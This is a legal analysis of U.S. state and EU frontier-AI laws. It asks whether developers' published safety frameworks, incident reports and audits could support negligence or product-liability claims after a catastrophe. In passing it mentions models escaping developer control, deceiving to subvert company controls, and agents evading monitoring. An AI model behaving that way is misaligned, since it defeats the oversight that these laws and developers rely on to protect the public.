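The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its strictest duties apply to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of model weights and the dangers of using models inside the company. The law does not specify how strict a threshold must be or which safeguards a developer must choose.

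Some of the information in system cards is now compulsory too. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It can publish these summaries in a system card.

The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. The definition therefore covers a model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen, but it may not cover one that attacks a city's water supply under a criminal's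 personal direction.

Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and large developers must not mislead the public about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances do not break these rules, but the duty to comply with the framework has no such exception.

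A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The attack on Hugging Face shows how narrow the definition of an incident is. Nobody is known to have been hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so OpenAI would have had to report the attack only if its models had used deception to subvert the company's controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count, and lawyers could argue about whether a hacking test qualifies.

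The maximum penalty for breaking these rules, including for failing to follow the framework, is $1 million per violation, which is no more than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. An earlier version of the bill was tougher. It would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee's analysis, but the final law does not. The maximum penalty was also cut from $10 million, according to a later California Legislature analysis.

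### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. An amendment negotiated by the governor and signed in March 2026 lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeats. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* lists the earlier maximums of $10 million and $30 million. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the law's framework and audit requirements begin a year later. All three laws use the same computing and revenue thresholds.

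| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to follow a framework begins | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
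| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Private right to sue for a violation | No clause either way | Not created | Not created |
| Duties and remedies under other laws | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved |

The laws differ in their wording on private suits. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, nothing in the law should be read "to establish, authorize or create a private right of action". The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final act, has a similar clause. SB 53 reserves only the civil penalty to the attorney general. It also lets employees sue over retaliation for reporting dangers, so a developer could argue that the legislature knew how to create a private claim and chose not to give victims one.

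All three laws leave ordinary negligence claims intact, unlike the bills that would have given developers immunity. SB 53 provides that its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", and the other two use almost the same words. New York's law also states that a developer may still argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm, which a defendant could have argued anyway.

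### A broken framework under California's negligence per se rule

The victims could sue for negligence and use SB 53 only to prove breach. They would not need a private right to sue under SB 53, because negligence per se in California is a presumption within an ordinary negligence claim. Plaintiff Magazine's *The admissibility of a defendant's written policies and procedures* quotes *Powell v. Pacific Electric* (1950), in which the Supreme Court of California let a jury consider a railway's own operating rule but said that breaking it "would not constitute negligence per se". The victims would argue that SB 53 has changed this for AI developers by making compliance with their own frameworks a statutory duty, so that breaking one raises a presumption of negligence.

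Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a biology filter on every public model above a certain threshold. It then switches the filter off on one model to make it respond faster, and a terrorist uses that model to make a pathogen that kills 200 people. Under California's *Evidence Code section 669*, the court presumes that the developer failed to take due care if the plaintiffs establish four things.

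The victims must first show that the developer violated a statute. Server logs could prove this if the promise was as firm as the one in the example. If the framework was vaguer, the two sides would argue about what it required, as OpenAI and its critics did over GPT-5.3-Codex. They might also argue about which document counts. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the new laws but kept its Preparedness Framework, so it could say that only the first is its framework under SB 53. The victims would reply that the law defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, whatever the company calls them.

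The violation must also have caused the injury. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se* (2025), the state's standard jury instruction, requires the violation to have been a substantial factor in the harm. One court quoted there said that plaintiffs must produce evidence of "a substantial probability" that the violation caused their injury, and the defendant must then prove that it did not. This could help victims who cannot reconstruct exactly what the missing filter would have blocked. Other violations of SB 53 usually would not meet the causation requirement. For example, publishing the framework three weeks late would not have helped the terrorist if the developer had kept the filter running.

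Next, the harm must be the kind the statute was designed to prevent. Mass death from a biological weapon clearly qualifies if the law's purpose was to prevent catastrophes. An attack that killed 20 people would be a harder case, because the law's definition starts above 50. The victims could answer that the filter was meant to reduce the risk of a mass killing and that the terrorist had attempted one. A hospital damaged by a human-directed cyberattack would have a weaker case, since the definition seems to exclude such attacks.

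The developer would also argue that SB 53 was designed to inform people rather than protect them. The legislature wrote that it intended "to create more transparency", but added in the same sentence that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care". The developer could read this as leaving care to other laws. The victims could respond that the law requires more than disclosure, because a developer that publishes an accurate framework and then ignores it has broken the law.

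The last requirement is that the victims belong to the class of people the statute protects. Those killed or injured should easily meet it, because the legislature gave protecting the public as a reason for the law. The requirement would exclude investors whose shares fell after the attack, since the law says lost equity value is not property damage.

The judge decides whether the statute was meant to prevent this kind of harm and protect these victims, and the jury normally decides whether the developer violated the statute and whether the violation caused the harm. If all four requirements are met, the jury must find the developer negligent unless the developer had an excuse. The developer would have to show that it did what a sensible person trying to obey the law would have done. It might succeed if a power failure had stopped the filter for ten minutes while engineers worked to restore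 it, but not if managers had switched the filter off for speed. According to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 420. Negligence per se*, courts should allow this excuse only in special cases.

### Whether "follow your own plan" is a standard of conduct

Even if the victims are among the people the statute protects, the judge could refuse to apply the rule. In *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), a child became severely ill after taking aspirin whose warning label was only in English, which his mother could not read. The Supreme Court of California refused to require a Spanish warning because lawmakers and regulators had required only English. The court explained that a statute matters in a negligence case because of "its formulation of a standard of conduct that the court adopts". Courts accept such a standard when a legislature has "generalized a standard from the experience of the community"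 and banned conduct likely to cause harm.

A developer would say that SB 53 contains no such standard. The legislature required a plan but did not decide whether any particular filter was necessary. Two companies with identical models could have different frameworks, so switching off the same filter would break the law at only one of them. Each could also change its standard by publishing a new framework and a justification. According to another decision quoted in the jury instruction, even a state agency cannot impose a duty of care unless the legislature has properly given it that power. It would be odd if a private company could impose one by revising its own framework.

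SB 53's history also helps the developer. The governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* quotes the lawyer Lily Li as saying that SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek penalties for harm caused by AI. A court that used SB 53 to support billions of dollars in damages would give a deliberately mild law much harsher effects.

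The victims would reply that the legislature did set a standard by requiring a company to do what it has told the public it will do to prevent a catastrophe. Some older laws also require companies to follow their own written plans. The eCFR's *Procedural manual for operations, maintenance, and emergencies* requires every operator of certain pipelines to "prepare and follow" a manual of written procedures. California's workplace rules require employers to write and carry out their own injury-prevention programmes. Lawmakers use this approach when companies know their own equipment better than a regulator does.

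The victims might draw an analogy to *Norman v. Life Care Centers* (2003). Dorothy Quartermaine, who was 87, fell several times in three weeks at a nursing home and died shortly after the last fall. ElderLawAnswers' *Violation of Nursing Home Regs Warrants Negligence Per Se Instruction* reports that state inspectors found the home had broken rules on care planning and on communicating with her doctor. A California appeal court held that the jury should have been instructed on negligence per se. A nursing home writes each resident's care plan itself, much as a developer writes its framework. But unlike a developer planning to prevent the first AI-assisted epidemic, the home plans for one person whose needs its staff can observe, and is regulated by a state with long experience of what good care planning involves.

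A duty that leaves room for the developer's judgment may still support a claim of negligence per se, at least in California. A Texas federal court's opinion, available from Justia, contrasts fixed traffic rules, such as driving on the correct side of the road, with rules that call for judgment, such as proceeding only when it is safe. California's courts are less strict about this distinction. Severson & Werson's *Jury Instructions, Particular Instructions, Negligence Per Se, 1, 3* describes a recent case about a driver who turned left across three lanes after cars in the first two had waved her through, and was hit in the third. The law required her to yield to any vehicle "close enough to constitute a hazard", which takes judgment, but the appeal court held that the trial judge should have given the negligence per se instruction. A developer's promise to run a named filter on every answer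 is more definite than that duty to yield.

On balance, the developer has the better argument. In *Ramirez*, the court said it would not adopt a statutory standard that imposed liability without fault. Automatically adopting a developer's framework as the legal standard could impose such liability, because a company that had promised a safeguard costing twice what it was worth would be presumed negligent for leaving it out. A judge could avoid this result by treating the framework as evidence, as in *Dillenbeck*. Victims would have their best chance in a case about a specific safeguard that several other developers had also promised, since the court could then say it was adopting something closer to a shared standard than one company's preference.

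Negligence per se would also work differently in other states. In Illinois, breaking a safety statute is only prima facie evidence of negligence, so a jury may find the defendant careless on that basis but does not have to. New York courts can treat breaking a statute that imposes a specific duty as negligence in itself. A developer there would argue that victims were using the rule to get around the clause on private suits, and the victims would cite the clause that preserves other remedies.

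The RAISE Act could also make a developer's framework easier to use as evidence in New York. Under *Gilson*, a judge must exclude a company's internal rule if it demands more than reasonable care. From January 2027, a large developer's framework will no longer be just an internal rule, because the Act will require the developer to comply with it. Victims could argue that *Gilson* therefore does not apply. The developer would answer that its promise to the state can still demand more than reasonable care, even though the Act obliges the developer to keep it.

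### The incentive to promise less

If a law punishes broken promises but does not say how much a developer must promise, cautious lawyers can make the promises vaguer. They can replace "we will run this filter on every answer" with "we will apply safeguards that we consider appropriate". The second version is very hard to violate, yet it still describes the company's approach to safeguards, which is roughly what SB 53 requires. New York requires slightly more, because the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject.

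The state penalties probably do little to encourage this, because $1 million is trivial for these companies. Negligence per se could encourage it much more, since one broken promise might then cost the company billions. This is another reason for courts to treat frameworks only as evidence.

Developers can also limit their legal duties by writing a modest framework for the statute and putting their stricter commitments in a separate public document that they call voluntary. If courts accept the separation, some of the most demanding promises will remain voluntary, though the ban on misleading statements would still cover what a company says about them when the subject is catastrophic risk.

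The laws limit how far a company can weaken its framework. The framework must still cover every required subject, and the company must explain publicly how it uses industry best practices and outside standards. If the company weakens a promise, it must publish its reasons, and a jury may later compare them with its internal emails. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a very weak framework would also offer little protection in an ordinary negligence case.

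### Reports and audits as evidence

Victims can use much of what these laws produce even if no court applies negligence per se. The legislatures of California and New York have already given victims some evidence of custom. Both found that the major developers had made it "an industry best practice" to create, use and publish frameworks. A developer without one would struggle to argue that frameworks were experimental or unusual. The finding does not cover which safeguards belong in a framework, so it would not help much in a dispute over a particular filter.

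A statute that does not establish negligence per se can still influence the standard of care. Two Californian practitioners, de Saint Phalle and Clay (2020), suggest in *The right way, or the lazy way* using such rules to show what an industry considers safe, with an expert to explain how they apply. In the filter example, an expert could testify that under SB 53 developers are expected to review their safeguards before release, that competitors do so, and that a proper review would have revealed that the filter was switched off.

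Incident reports will help show when a company learned of a problem. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period can start when a developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A developer that reports in March that its agents evaded its monitoring would struggle to claim in June that it didn't know they could. If a report were late, the company would have to search its own records to establish when staff first knew.

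Under the state laws, incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use are exempt from public-records requests, and developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety. But this exemption does not by itself let a company withhold its own copy in a lawsuit. Developers must also keep the redacted information for five years, so a victim's lawyer will know that it exists and can ask a judge to order the developer to disclose it under conditions that protect it.

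Illinois's audits could be the most useful source of evidence. Victims often cannot tell from a published framework whether the company followed it. From 2028, an auditor with no financial interest in the developer will check this every year, with access to unredacted documents. According to Latham & Watkins, the auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the company's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

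If an auditor reported in March that a filter was often off, and an attacker got through in September while it was off again, the report would be strong evidence that the company knew about the problem. A favourable audit would help the developer show that it was careful, but would not prove that the safeguards were good enough, because the auditor checks compliance with the Illinois law, which lets the company choose its safeguards.

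The hearsay rule may limit the use of an audit to prove its findings, since the auditor is not the developer's employee. California's courts have been cautious about similar documents. Lewis Brisbois' *Daily Blast June 5, 2013* (2013) describes an appeal ruling that a trial judge should not have admitted a state health department's citation and list of deficiencies. The court thought the citation untrustworthy because it relied on other sources, and the most prejudicial parts were the investigator's conclusions and the plan of correction. A plaintiff could avoid some of this problem by offering an audit only to show what the developer had been told, and using logs and witnesses to prove the fault itself.

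Li told IAPP that consumers might also use the same disclosures as evidence of unfair or deceptive practices. A customer who paid for a model because its developer said the safeguards were running could bring such a claim even if no catastrophe had occurred, although the damages might be no more than the price of a subscription.

### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to report serious incidents without undue delay, and to protect the model against theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine developers up to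 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Unlike SB 53, Article 55 directly requires a developer to mitigate risk, whatever it has promised. Article 55 does not specify how, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, does. A developer that signs the Code's safety and security chapter agrees to write and follow a framework, set the levels of risk it will accept, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code, and Meta refused.

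Signing the Code is voluntary. Developers may rely on it to show that they are meeting Article 55, but those that have not signed can show this by other adequate means. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Formal European standards would have a stronger effect. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, which Hurwitz and Lu quote, models that conform to these standards "shall be presumed to be in conformity" with the requirements the standards cover. This presumption concerns compliance with the Act, so it would not by itself defeat a claim for compensation.

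The AI Act does not itself give victims a right to damages. The Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based claims involving AI, which would have made causation easier to prove after some breaches, but withdrew it in 2025. Each country's law therefore still governs negligence. In Germany, for example, someone who breaks a law meant to protect others can be liable for the resulting harm. Victims there would have to persuade a court that Article 55 is such a law, and they would face many of the same questions as under California's section 669.

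### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Models released before then will mostly fall under the older rules, unless a later update changes them enough to make them new products. Under the directive, an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

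The directive covers death, personal injury and damage to private property, but not damage to property used only for business. Victims do not have to be customers, so passengers exposed to a pathogen on a train could sue. Only individuals can claim, which excludes a company such as Hugging Face. A developer might argue that its model only gave the attacker information, which is not a product under the directive's introductory recitals. Courts will have to decide whether a model's answer is information or part of how the software works.

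Developers' documents could help victims show that a model was defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts consider how the manufacturer presented it. A public promise to block help with biological weapons could therefore raise the level of safety that people are entitled to expect. The promise would still be relevant if a criminal misused the model, because a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability for its own defect.

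Victims can also obtain the developer's unpublished documents. Once they have presented enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. This will matter most in European countries that have nothing like American discovery. If the developer does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. A company might therefore hurt its case more by withholding the internal tests behind its system card than by disclosing them.

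The court must also presume a defect if the victim shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of damage that occurred. The Code of Practice is voluntary, and developers can comply with the AI Act in other ways, so breaking the Code does not trigger the presumption on its own. But a breach of the Code may help prove a breach of Article 55, which is mandatory. If a developer told the AI Office that a filter was its main protection against biological misuse and then switched it off without a substitute, a victim could argue that the developer had stopped mitigating the risk.

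It is unsettled whether Article 55 is itself a product safety requirement. Victims would stress that the Act defines systemic risk to include harm to public health and safety. Developers would reply that Article 55 governs how a company manages risks across the Union, not how safe a product must be for any one person. The same difficulty arises under SB 53, but European victims have a stronger text because Article 55 requires companies to mitigate risks as well as follow a plan.

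The directive also makes causation easier to prove. If a victim has established a defect and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from it, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. The court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the victim shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. A developer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with evidence that the attacker got the crucial instructions from a textbook.

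Many European countries also let a manufacturer escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. A system card could defeat this defence. If the developer had reported before release that testers could get past its biology filter, it could not claim that the weakness was impossible to discover.
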